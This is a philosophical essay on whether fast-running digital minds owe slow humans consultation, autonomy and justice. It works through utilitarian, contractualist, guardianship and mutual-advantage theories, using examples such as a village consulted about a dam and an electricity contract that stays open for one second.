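Simple utilitarianism implies that we should hand over everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful. Most moral theories reject this, and many forbid taking one person's property because another would enjoy it more. But Shulman and Bostrom show that ordinary principles also cause problems. If a state pays everyone the same basic income and digital minds multiply quickly, the payment will fall below what a human needs to live on. If the state instead gives the money to whoever benefits most, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before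 it funds a day for a human.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do, and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should find this about 99.99% as good as giving humans nothing. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew ten-thousandfold, humanity's share would equal all the wealth there is today. The paper compares the arrangement to how societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, and its examples are the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

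The compromise is attractive for energy, land and money, where a tiny share of an enormous total can be plenty. It doesn't help when slow people need time, because economic growth doesn't create more of it. For example, 0.01% of a thirty-day consultation is about four minutes.

### A thirty-day consultation

Suppose 1,000 minds that run at 1,000 times human speed want to dam a stream to cool their machines. A village of 300 people lies below the site, and the law gives the villagers thirty days to comment. Each mind waits about 82 subjective years, so together they wait about 82,000 person-years.

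Suppose that consulting the villagers would lead to a better site for the dam, and that this would be worth one good year of life to each of them, or 300 good years in total. Dividing 300 by the 82,000 subjective years of waiting gives about 0.37%, equivalent to about 32 hours of good living a year. If waiting makes each subjective year worse by more than that, the simple sum of welfare is higher if the dam is built without consulting them.

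The calculation could justify a shorter consultation, but not one long enough to be much use to a human. Each extra day adds about 2,700 subjective person-years of waiting for the fast minds, and ten minutes adds 19, so a utilitarian planner might give the village ten minutes and consider that generous.

Larger losses to the village change the result less than one might expect. If the villagers have forty years left to live on average, they have 12,000 person-years left in total. If waiting makes each subjective year 15% less good, the month's delay would be a greater loss in the total than the death of the whole village. A sophisticated utilitarian would also count the fear and distrust that such killings would cause, but fast minds feel fear too, and these effects could favor either side.

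The minds are also hard to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that one model on one cluster of computer chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. If a company running such a system asks for permission to build a dam, it is unclear whether one mind is waiting or a hundred. The figure of 82,000 could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred, apart from any uncertainty about how unpleasant the wait is.

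### Minds that need not live through the wait

Unlike a human being, a digital mind might be able to skip a month. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson estimated the speed of the slowest emulations. A slower emulation costs less to compute but just as much to store, so slowing down saves money only until storage becomes the main expense. In his middle estimate, that happens at one ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, the mind would experience the villagers' thirty days as about a quarter of a millisecond, and their answer would seem to come immediately. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* mentions that, as an alternative to death, an emulation might also archive itself and wake up now and then to see what has happened.

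This works only if a paused mind feels nothing during the pause. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) repeats a question from the philosopher Derek Shiller: if someone stops a computation midway through an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later, does the experience last the whole interval, or does the subject feel nothing during it? The second answer seems far more natural, since no thinking happens while the machine is stopped, and it would make pausing much like dreamless sleep.

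A mind that pauses for thirty days while its rivals keep running still falls 82 subjective years behind them. When it resumes, its skills may be obsolete and its friends may have forgotten it. If it rents its hardware by the calendar month, it also loses 82 years of life it could have had. The thousand minds could pause together and have one another's company when they resume, but they would fall behind everyone else.

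The minds could also keep running and do something else while they wait, as people who apply for planning permission usually do. The 82,000 person-years measure how much time passes for the minds, which may be very different from how much they lose. A mind with other work might hardly notice the delay, while one whose life's project was the dam would suffer badly and benefit most from pausing.

### Whether felt duration is what matters

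If we count the wait in calendar time, 1,000 minds waiting thirty days comes to only 82 person-years. The villagers' 300 years easily outweigh that, unless each year of waiting is as bad as losing more than three and a half good years. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that we have no good reason to prefer subjective time to calendar time when measuring pleasures and pains.

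He begins by asking what it means for a pain to feel longer. The experience itself must differ, not just the person's belief about the time, because someone who wrongly thinks her six-minute pain lasted five minutes is no better off. He examines two theories of what that difference is.

The first comes from the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, who studied reports of time seeming to slow down during accidents. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On this theory, events seem slow because the person's thoughts have sped up in comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible, but he can't see why a pain would be worse just because the thoughts alongside it were faster.

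On the second theory, from Carla Merino-Rajme, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Mogensen asks why cutting the same pain into more frames should make it worse. Frames can't simply be the units of pain, because a mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count, and its pains would still be worse if they lasted longer.

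More frames might be worse if our experience were a series of flashes with unconscious gaps between them. A faster mind could then have shorter gaps, so more of each minute would contain pain. But the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, which is the measure the theory was supposed to replace. The increase is also limited, since if the gaps are as long as the flashes, closing them can only double the pain. A mind running 1,000 times faster could suffer 1,000 times as much only if ordinary people were unconscious for at least 99.9% of their waking lives.

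Many people are more impressed by a thought experiment in which a computer recreates the whole life of a woman called Simone, once over several decades and once in under an hour. Every experience is the same from the inside, so the fast life seems to contain just as much pain and pleasure as the slow one. Mogensen replies that experiences can be indistinguishable from the inside without being equally bad. He imagines two minds with almost no memory, one in constant pain for one second and the other in the same pain for two. Neither mind could tell any instant *t* of the first pain from the instant 2*t* of the second, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

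When Mogensen (2023) presented a draft of *Welfare and felt duration* online, a reader offered a version of the thought experiment that doesn't depend on computers. Two identical brains go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. The reader thought that any plausible theory should give their pleasures and pains the same value. Mogensen replied that he hadn't tried to prove otherwise, only to argue that a model of the mind that leaves out clock time can't show that clock time is irrelevant.

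Mogensen's example of the two constant pains seems too simple to settle the matter. Those pains contain no events, so only a clock can show that one is longer. Simone's life contains thousands of nights, quarrels and headaches, and her fast copy goes through every one. If clock time were the right measure, the owner who squeezed a week of toothache into ten minutes really would have spared the emulation nearly all of it. He is right that the subjective principle needs an argument, but this consequence is a good reason to doubt the alternative.

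In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his argument, Mogensen gives a 10–30% probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. The researcher Jason Schukraft had put it at 70%. Mogensen also concludes that we should give fast digital minds much less extra weight than we otherwise might.

Fast minds could get less extra weight and still get a lot. Suppose we apply his lower figure to fast minds and think there is a 10% chance that their experiences count 1,000 times as much per calendar hour as ours and a 90% chance that they count the same. On average, their experiences would count about 100 times as much. The village would then lose if waiting made each subjective year worse by about 4%. Someone who averages over moral theories this way needs to be very confident that Mogensen is right before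 the doubt helps slow people much. Even if they were completely confident, a digital population could still outweigh slow people through numbers, which is one of Shulman and Bostrom's other routes.

Speed seems to matter less if well-being depends on getting what one wants. The same reader pointed out that if two people both want to marry, have children and see less suffering in the world, running one of them at double speed wouldn't obviously make her wishes count double. If the thousand minds lose only the satisfaction of having their dam this month, the multiplier may not apply to them.

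### Rights and individual complaints

All these sums depend on the assumption that enough small losses to some people can justify a large loss to others. Many people think rights prevent this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves acknowledge that treating someone as a person may involve strict limits, such as a ban on killing her or taking her property without her consent. If the dam would flood the villagers' own orchards, the fast minds would need the villagers' permission, however long they had to wait for it.

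Rights help the villagers less if the minds own the whole valley and the dam would only dry up a stream that the villagers like to swim in. The villagers would then need a right to be consulted, and the two sides dispute whether they have one. Many believers in rights also think that a large enough total harm can override them. If a thousand minds each wait 82 years, their waits add up to about a thousand human lifetimes, and McMahan also uses a thousand lives to illustrate when killing an innocent person might be justified. To deny that these waits could override the villagers' rights, a believer in rights has to explain why we shouldn't add up waits as if they were deaths.

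In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only because of what it would do to an individual, so a crowd can't combine its small complaints into a large one. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him, however many people are watching.

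*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom miss the same distinction and conflate two kinds of outweighing. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual who gains more than any human could, but the first route they list is rapid copying, which produces more individuals without giving any of them more to gain. Under Scanlon's theory, the number of copies would not matter, only how much each one stood to lose.

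Comparing individual complaints would still take speed into account, because it removes the factor of a thousand that comes from the number of minds but not the factor of a thousand that comes from how fast they run. A television viewer misses fifteen minutes of football, while each of the minds above the village waits 82 years, which would give anyone a serious complaint.

The possibility of pausing therefore matters more on Scanlon's view than on the utilitarian one. A mind that can sleep through the month or work on something else has a fairly weak complaint, and a villager who may lose her home without a hearing has a strong one. The fast mind would have the stronger complaint if a fault were causing it agony, it could not pause, and engineers needed to run a cable past the village to repair it. Thirty days of consultation would then mean 82 years of agony, and no villager could reasonably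 insist on that to protect the view from her home, even though only one mind would be suffering. Comparing individual complaints thus protects slow people from being outnumbered, but still gives priority to a fast mind when it has more at stake.

### People who choose to stay slow

The villagers' case looks weaker if they could have sped up but chose not to. At 1,000 times human speed, they could have spent thirty subjective days on their comments and finished in 43 minutes. Nearly all of the wait would then result from their preference for slow living, and the fast minds might reasonably ask why they should have to wait.

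Ronald Dworkin gave the standard argument for this kind of complaint in his two 1981 essays titled *What Is Equality?* He imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately acquires expensive tastes. If justice meant making everyone equally happy, society would have to give Louis extra money to make him as content as people with simpler tastes. Dworkin thought this plainly unfair to those people. He argued that justice should give people fair shares of resources and leave each person to pay for the life she prefers. But he thought people with disabilities should get the compensation that people would have insured themselves for if they had all faced the same risk of disability.

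On this view, only a villager who cannot speed up has a claim to compensation. One who refuses might have to buy her thirty days from the minds or accept that they will decide without her. An obvious reply is that when she formed her taste for living at ordinary human speed, it held nobody up, because other people had not yet become faster. G. A. Cohen made a similar point against Dworkin in 1989, arguing that someone who couldn't help forming an expensive taste, or can't now get rid of it, shouldn't have to bear the cost. But Dworkin's theory measures a person's share by what others give up for it, even if they gave up nothing when she formed her taste. Someone who has always loved a quiet beach must likewise pay more for a house there once it becomes fashionable.

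Refusing to speed up is probably not a taste like Louis's, either. A woman who thinks a destructive brain scan would kill her would be paying for the delay in order to stay alive.

Elizabeth Anderson rejected this approach in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She argued that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, and that its purpose is to end oppression, not to correct for bad luck. Her examples include an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. Under a theory that makes people fully responsible for their choices, the ambulance crew could apparently leave him at the roadside. Anderson thinks that a society of equals must guarantee its members whatever they need to function as equal citizens throughout their lives, and that nobody should lose this guarantee through a choice, even a foolish one.

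Her view doesn't require fast minds to pay for everything a slow person might want. The villager couldn't demand an income as large as theirs, or insist that they perform their plays slowly enough for her to follow. But if she can't answer a lawsuit, vote or object to a dam before the decision is final, she is no longer their equal in public life, whether or not she chose to be slow.

Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of brain emulation, reached a similar conclusion about emulations that run at the wrong speed for their society. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Random Rights Are Bad*, Sandberg argues that human rights usually depend on dealing with other people and institutions, so emulated people need access to real-time interaction to have those rights. Hanson objects that this reasoning would also forbid people to live in remote places or refuse a smartphone. As one of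 his readers pointed out, that doesn't follow if the holder can give up the right. For example, a villager with a right to thirty days to answer may still choose to answer on the first day.

Hanson's worry about the burden of such requirements is harder to dismiss. He thinks they tend to remove options, much as a law requiring food trucks to provide waiters and tablecloths would close them. If consulting a village takes each fast mind 82 years, fast minds may prefer to build where no slow people live. The villagers would keep their stream, but perhaps no fast mind would want to open a hospital there.

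## The view that slow people should become wards of faster ones

Fast minds that don't want to wait 82 years for a villager's answer could get someone else to answer for her. Courts can already make a person the ward of a guardian, who can then legally make some or all of the ward's decisions. They do this mostly for people with severe dementia or serious intellectual disabilities, and the guardian has a duty to act for the ward's good. Slow people in a fast society might seem to need guardians in the same way.

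### Wikler's argument

The philosopher Daniel Wikler made the case in "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement", a chapter in a 2009 collection. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. In a passage that Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes, Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities often don't seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to a city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but other people have built the city to suit themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

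1. People are competent if they can manage the ordinary tasks of their society without serious danger to themselves.
2. The majority may arrange society to suit itself, even if this makes some tasks too hard for a minority.
3. If people can't manage those tasks safely, others may restrict their liberties to protect them and other people, while leaving them as much choice as is safe.
4. An intellectually enhanced majority might build a society that ordinary people couldn't manage safely.
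5. The enhanced majority could therefore restrict ordinary people's liberties on the same ground.

Wikler says that the enhanced would be within their rights to make the unenhanced their wards. He then asks whether we should always distrust self-appointed guardians, or whether we dislike the idea only because this time we would be the wards.

Wikler's argument is compatible with everyone above some threshold having equal moral status. People can restrict someone's choices without thinking that person matters less than they do, as parents do when they won't let a small child cross a main road alone.

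Wikler's claim that a majority may arrange society to suit itself is easier to attack. Suppose a council removes the handrails from the town hall stairs, finds that old people fall, and bars them from the building for their own safety. The danger is real, but the council created it and could cheaply remove it. Wikler could reply that mortgages, tax returns and motor traffic have also made life harder for some people, and hardly anyone would give them up. That seems right, but then whether a majority may make a task harder depends on what it gains, what others lose, and how much an easier version would cost. In a 1979 article on people with mild intellectual disabilities, Wikler himself treated the difficulty of everyday tasks as partly a question of justice.

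### A contract that stays open for one second

Wikler wrote about intelligence and did not apply his argument to speed, but it can be extended. Suppose electricity suppliers offer contracts that stay open for one second. A mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed has the equivalent of about 17 minutes to read one and reply. A slow customer could understand the contract in twenty minutes, but she can read only about four words in one second. If every supplier sells electricity this way, she can't safely buy any, and by Wikler's reasoning a guardian could buy it for her.

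More time would make this customer competent, but it might not help someone who finds city life too complicated, so her case is closer to that of the old people on the stairs. The supplier could hold its price for twenty minutes, which would be two weeks to a fast mind, and charge her a little extra to cover the risk that prices change in the meantime.

The number of contracts is a harder problem. A fast household that reviews one contract each subjective week gets through about 143 in a calendar day. A slow person who spent twenty minutes on each would need nearly 48 hours to review one day's contracts. She is competent to make any one of these decisions but doesn't have time to make them all, so she would have to leave most of them to someone else. Unlike a ward, she could choose and instruct that person herself.

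### Gentzel's reply

Michael Gentzel, in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023), answers Wikler from classical liberalism, a tradition that puts individual liberty before most other political aims. He accepts that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but denies that it allows enhanced people to do the same to people of normal ability just because they are more capable.

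This reply works only if ordinary people still count as competent after a cleverer majority has rebuilt the world around them. John Stuart Mill suggested a suitable standard in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may not restrict an adult's liberty merely for her own good, but made an exception for those who could not yet be "guided to their own improvement by conviction or persuasion". A villager who changes her mind about a dam after a week's thought passes this test, however quickly her neighbours think and however complicated their contracts.

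Mill himself used the standard to defend despotism as a legitimate way to govern peoples he called barbarians, provided that the aim was to improve them. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years. Indians could obviously respond to reasons, but the Company benefited from the belief that they weren't ready to govern themselves. Fast minds that stood to gain from slow people's land might make the same mistake.

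The reason for leaving competent adults alone also matters. *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about expensive tastes), finds two arguments in Mill. One is utilitarian, and Dworkin thinks it gives us only a presumption against interfering. Adults usually know their own interests best, but a fast mind that had studied a slow woman for the equivalent of several years might know them better. An article in *Reason* bases political equality on the similar idea that nobody has access to absolute truth, so nobody may impose his values on others. That argument would give slow people little protection if fast minds kept turning out to be right.

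The fast minds would probably know more about electricity contracts than about how a slow person should live. They could predict her bill to the penny, but that wouldn't settle whether she should heat the spare room for her grandson's visits.

Mill's other argument, as Dworkin reads him, rests on the value of free choice itself, so it doesn't depend on who would choose best. Dworkin thinks even this argument allows some paternalism. Mill, for example, thought the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the contract would end the freedom that justifies letting him make contracts. A fast society could likewise refuse to let a slow person sign away control of her whole future, but it would still have to let her make ordinary bad deals, such as paying too much for electricity.

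### Whether an absolute standard would be arbitrary

A standard that compared people only with one another would also be a problem for guardians, who could become wards themselves a decade later. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) raises the worry that if enhancements improve quickly, each enhanced cohort will be in danger of losing out to the next. If fast minds ran at many different speeds, as Hanson expects, a slow human's guardian might have a guardian of its own. Wikler measures people against tasks instead, but if the fastest minds set the tasks, the outcome could be much the same.

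American doctors often use a standard of competence that looks absolute. Under this standard, as described in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum 2026), a patient is competent to consent if she can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her, and reason about her options. A slow person has all of these abilities, since none of them has to be exercised within a second.

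How much a slow person needs to understand depends on what others offer her. Bromwich and Millum imagine Medhi, a man with moderate dementia and leukaemia who has given blood for years. He can't grasp that a proposed drug trial is meant to find out what the drug does to the body, and he believes the trial will cure him. They think he should not decide about the trial alone. But he knows what giving blood involves, and it would be absurd to require someone else's permission for it, even though he can't keep in mind how it differs from giving plasma. A slow person might understand some of the things fast minds invent as poorly as Medhi understands the trial, and still be perfectly able to decide about her house, her doctor and her vote.

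Bromwich and Millum's theory separates two rights that others treat as one. A person has the power to consent, or to give away what she owns, if she can value things. She has a claim against paternalistic interference if she has the more demanding capacity to be responsible for her decisions. Ordinary adults have both capacities and keep them when the people around them become faster.

This is probably the best basis for Gentzel's reply, but someone could object that a slow person isn't responsible for a contract she had one second to read. She isn't, and that is a good reason to cancel the contract, but not to put her under guardianship, since she would have been responsible for her answer if the supplier had given her twenty minutes.

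The standard may still seem suspiciously convenient for us, since it requires roughly as much autonomy as most adults already have. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, argue that people could become more autonomous by improving their reasoning, because reasoning is important in many theories of autonomy. If autonomy could go far beyond ours, why should our level be roughly what someone needs to run their own life?

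A defender of the absolute standard can reply that the slow person has to live with her decision, and can explain it and take responsibility for it, even if someone else could have decided better. The standard's threshold is vague, as it is with teenagers, but the existence of fast minds does not raise it.

A drawback of this answer is that it entitles slow people to make choices that fast minds will find terrible. Adults already have that freedom when they marry unwisely or put their savings into a risky business. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, courts in England and Wales may not treat someone as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise.

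Slow people's right to make their own decisions would be less secure if the standard of competence rose with the stakes. Some bioethicists think a patient needs more competence to make a riskier choice. Allen Buchanan, for example, defends a single threshold for moral status but accepts a sliding scale for decisions. DeMarco (2002) argues against such scales in *Competence and Paternalism*. If people in a fast economy could easily lose everything through one mistake, a sliding scale could let slow people make minor choices, such as what to eat, but prevent them from selling their homes.

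### Support instead of guardianship

A court can appoint a guardian for some of a person's decisions and leave the rest to her. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and favours limited guardianship, which covers only the decisions a person can't make. A slow person might then have a guardian for electricity contracts but make all her other decisions without needing anyone's permission.

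Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to use them, for example by signing a lease. States must also provide the support people need to use this capacity, and ensure that the support respects the person's will and preferences, is free of conflicts of interest, and is regularly reviewed by an independent body. The article also protects disabled people's right to own property and control their own money.

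In 2014 the committee of experts that monitors the Convention concluded that Article 12 requires states to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which a helper may explain options or pass on a person's wishes, but the person still makes the decision. The committee rejected taking away someone's legal capacity because she fails a test of mental ability, the step Wikler's argument relies on. It said that if serious efforts fail to reveal what a person wants, her helpers should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on their own view of what is good for her.

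Nearly every state has ratified the Convention, but few have done everything the committee asks. Canada and Australia declared when they joined that they would keep substitute decision-making in some circumstances. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 went furthest by largely ending guardianship for disabled adults. Ireland began to abolish adult wardship in 2023, but its courts can still appoint a representative for someone who can't make a decision even with help.

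Courts have been cautious too. Spain replaced its guardianship law in 2021, and within days its Supreme Court imposed support on a man who didn't want it, because his compulsive hoarding had filled his home with rubbish. In *A.-M.V. v. Finland* (2017), a man with an intellectual disability wanted to move to the far north to live with his former foster parents. His court-appointed mentor refused, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his rights.

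It is unclear whether the Convention would cover slow people. Under it, disabled people include those whose long-term impairments, together with barriers in society, may hinder their full participation. Slow people would face many barriers in a fast society, but a court might rule that thinking at ordinary human speed is not an impairment.

Supported decision-making would suit slow people well. A helper could ask the electricity customer how much she wants to spend, whether she minds being tied to one supplier, and how warm she likes the house, then apply her answers to each one-second offer. She would read almost none of the contracts, but her preferences would determine which ones the helper accepted. If an offer raised something she had never considered, the helper would have to ask her, and the supplier would have to wait or lose the sale. Fast minds might prefer guardians because a guardian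 could answer at once.

### Protecting the ward and clearing the way

Wikler would let the majority restrict people's liberties mainly to protect them from serious harm, but also to protect others. Fast minds might instead want to restrict slow people for holding them up. Suppose an exchange bars slow traders because each order takes them five minutes. The rule might be fair, like a minimum speed on a motorway, but it doesn't protect the traders, and it gives nobody the right to manage their savings.

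Mill's harm principle, which Cholbi (2016) discusses, allows interference with someone's liberty of action to prevent harm to others. A fast mind that claimed to be harmed by delay would need to show that the slow person was denying it something it had a right to. An unpleasant wait, even one of several subjective years, would not be enough by itself. People delay and inconvenience one another all the time, and if all of that counted as harm in Mill's sense, his principle would protect almost no liberty.

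The two kinds of restriction also create different obligations. People who exclude someone for their own convenience may owe her compensation or another way to trade. If they call the exclusion guardianship, they can claim to have done her a favour, and they can also take control of her property.

Something like this happened in Oklahoma in the 1920s. Many Osage people had grown rich from oil, but federal law limited how much of their own money many of them could receive unless officials certified them as competent. Courts appointed guardians for people considered incompetent, which gave the guardians, often local white businessmen and lawyers, access to their wards' money. Some guardians stole from their wards or sold them goods at inflated prices.

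People who refuse to speed up could lose liberties without being made wards. *Two-tier society*, from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, suggests that a liberal society might regard their exclusion from certain social positions as self-inflicted and therefore not unjust. Nobody would have to claim that the exclusion was for their own good. But a would-be guardian might use the same refusal to justify wardship, arguing that only an incompetent person would turn down such a beneficial procedure.

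*Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar 2025) describes a society in which genetic enhancements are safe, affordable and clearly beneficial, but many people refuse them because they distrust the government, scientists and large companies. Bognar regards such resistance to evidence as irrational, but the decent liberal state he imagines doesn't impose the procedures, though it may subsidise them and persuade people to accept them. If refusing to become faster proved incompetence, a slow person could prove herself competent only by ceasing to be slow. We don't appoint guardians for adults who refuse vaccines, even though their reasons are weaker than those of someone who refuses a destructive brain scan because she thinks it would kill her.

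### Who could check a fast guardian

Guardians sometimes abuse their power, so someone has to be able to remove them. *Legal Paternalism* (1980) gives the example of parents who abuse their children. The state takes the children away because the parents have proved unfit custodians of the children's rights. This works, when it does, because a judge can understand what the parents did even if the child doesn't.

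If the guardian is a fast mind, a slow judge may be little better able than the ward to check its work. A guardian that makes 143 contracts a day makes over 52,000 a year, and it can spend the equivalent of centuries preparing an explanation for any that look odd. A fast judge could read everything, but slow people would then have to trust the judge as well as the guardian. If fast minds as a group gained from cheap land, the judge might share the guardian's interest in finding that a ward's house had sold for a fair price.

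Claims to superior ability need particular scrutiny when they bring power over others. A guardian could be wiser than its ward in every respect and still put its own interests first. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* warns that even a bogus science of moral enhancement could produce arbitrary inequalities in political power or help authoritarians rule. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, are more hopeful that enhancement could make people better citizens, but they take seriously the worry that an elite might become expert at politics and use its skill to serve itself.

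Dividing the guardian's power would help. The paper that favours limited guardianship also denies that a specially appointed advocate is always the best representative, and recommends that parents, professionals and legal advocates share decisions. For a slow person, the equivalents might be a relative who knows what she cares about, a fast adviser, and a second fast mind whose pay depends on finding the adviser's mistakes. The two fast minds could still collude, particularly if they would meet again in many other cases.

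Slow people could also check results without following the reasoning that led to them. A ward can see whether her heating works, whether she still owns her house, and how much money is in her account. Most of us judge surgeons and accountants this way. But a patient guardian could keep her affairs looking sound for years while arranging to take everything at the end.

A court could let the guardian act at once only on reversible decisions. To sell the ward's house, move her to another town or agree to surgery, the guardian would need her consent, and she would have time to think at human speed and an independent adviser to consult. She would face only a few such decisions a year, so a slow judge could examine each one. She should also be able to ask for a new guardian without proving what the old one did wrong, because a ward who can't follow her guardian's actions can't prove much about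 them.

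## The view that rights depend on mutual advantage

A long tradition in philosophy holds that people owe one another justice because each of them gains when the others keep its rules. If that is the only reason, fast minds that gained nothing from slow people would owe them no justice, though they might still treat them kindly.

### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume described a case like this in 1751, in section III of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property against us: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

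Suppose the retired teacher has moved to a cottage, and fast minds want to run a cable through it. If she is in the position of Hume's creatures, kind fast minds will leave her alone or find her another pleasant cottage. She can thank them, but she can't complain of injustice if they later decide otherwise, because she never had a claim to the cottage that bound them.

Hume argues that the rules of justice get all their authority from being useful. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother with property, and after a shipwreck nobody should respect it at the cost of drowning. The rules are useful between these extremes, where people have to work for what they need and do better if they leave one another's possessions alone. But the strong suffer no inconvenience from robbing creatures too weak to retaliate, so Hume calls the rules useless there. The rules would be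 very useful to the creatures, but he doesn't count this because he thinks such unequal parties don't form a society, and he considers only what is useful to a society.

Hume's examples should worry anyone who hopes to rely on the kindness of the more powerful. He thinks animals are plainly in this position. He says that Europeans' superiority over the Indians tempted them to imagine that the Indians were in it too, and that the Europeans abandoned the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. Men in many nations also kept women from owning property, though he thinks women commonly won their rights back by charm. Slow humans might find charm harder to use, since a one-second smile would seem to last about 17 minutes to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed.

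Hume thought that justice starts within families, then spreads through a society and between societies as people find it useful to deal with one another, and that it has no force beyond that. On this view, its reach could presumably shrink too. If fast minds gradually stopped trading with slow people, those people would lose their claim to justice without having done anything to forfeit it.

### Hobbes and the quicker mind

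Slow humans might not be as powerless as Hume's creatures. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that no human is that powerless against another. One man may be stronger than another or "of quicker mind", but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others. Everyone therefore has something to fear from everyone else, which gives them a reason to make peace.

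Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength, because he took prudence to be only experience, which "equal time equally bestows on all men". That is plausible for people who think at about the same speed. But a mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed would get a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, so equal time would not make it and a human equal in prudence.

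Plots would also become harder. If ten slow people spent three hours planning to cut a data centre's power, the fast minds inside would have four months of their own time to notice and prepare. Slow people could still do some harm, particularly if many of them worked in power stations, and on Hobbes's assumptions their safety would depend on keeping that ability. This is an ugly basis for rights, because it gives slow people a reason to hold on to control of the electricity supply and fast minds a reason to take it from them. Once the fast minds have that control, it also gives nobody grounds to object to what they do with it.

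### What a slow person could bargain for

The most developed modern theory of this kind is in the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier starts with people who each want to do as well as possible for themselves. If they all cheat whenever it benefits them, they end up worse off than if they had all kept the rules. He concludes that it is rational to become someone who keeps fair agreements with others who will keep them too, and that morality consists of the rules such people would agree on.

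They would still have to settle who gets what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier's rule compares what each party concedes with the most it could have hoped for:

relative concession = (best share − actual share) ÷ (best share − share without an agreement)

The parties should choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain and proposed that cooperators should make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A party's proportionate gain is what it gains from cooperating, divided by the most it could have gained. Proportionate gain equals one minus relative concession, so the two rules pick the same outcome if they measure gains from the same starting point.

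Suppose a slow farmer owns a field beside a cold river. Using the field for cooling would save a fast firm £110,000 compared with the next best site and cost the farmer £10,000 in lost grazing, so cooperation would create a gain of £100,000. Neither side could hope for more than the whole gain, because the other would then lose from the deal and walk away. If they split the gain equally, each concedes half, and any other split would make one of them concede more. The farmer would then get £60,000, which covers the lost grazing and gives him half the gain.

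That is a generous share, but the farmer gets it only if there is a gain to divide. If the firm invents a better way of cooling and the field now saves it only £10,010, the gain is £10 and the farmer's half is £5. If the field saves it less than £10,000, the two have no reason to make a deal.

Slowness can use up the gain from a deal even when the field keeps its value. If waiting a week for the farmer's decision costs the firm £100,000, there is no gain left to divide. Slow people could therefore own things that fast minds want and still not be worth dealing with. The farmer also couldn't claim part of what fast minds produce by trading with one another, because Gauthier limits each party's claim to gains that it helps to create.

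Gauthier's theory does protect the farmer from extortion. Neither side may bring to the bargain anything it gained by making the other worse off, so the firm may not flood the field and then charge the farmer for draining it. But Gauthier justifies this limit by arguing that people won't reliably keep an agreement that began in coercion. A firm that wants the field and doesn't need the farmer's cooperation doesn't have to care whether he would keep an agreement, so this argument gives it no reason to leave him alone. Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves out animals and people with the most severe congenital disabilities. It would also leave out slow humans unless trade with them stayed worthwhile, as some economists expect.

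### Attempts to include people with little to offer

Some philosophers who accept Gauthier's general approach think it can include more people. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that the agreement is purely hypothetical, so a being isn't excluded just because it can't consent to a real one. This helps slow people a little, because a customer who can't answer an offer within one second isn't outside morality for that reason. But she still qualifies only if others gain by including her.

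The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lawrence Becker that many disabled people can contribute to society, or could with accommodation or rehabilitation, so society gains by paying for that help. For those who can't contribute, he proposes a social insurance scheme that benefits everyone who joins, because anyone may become disabled. Fast minds might also want insurance against becoming slow. If speed costs money, a fast mind that went bankrupt might have to run at human speed, and it would then benefit from laws that protect slow minds.

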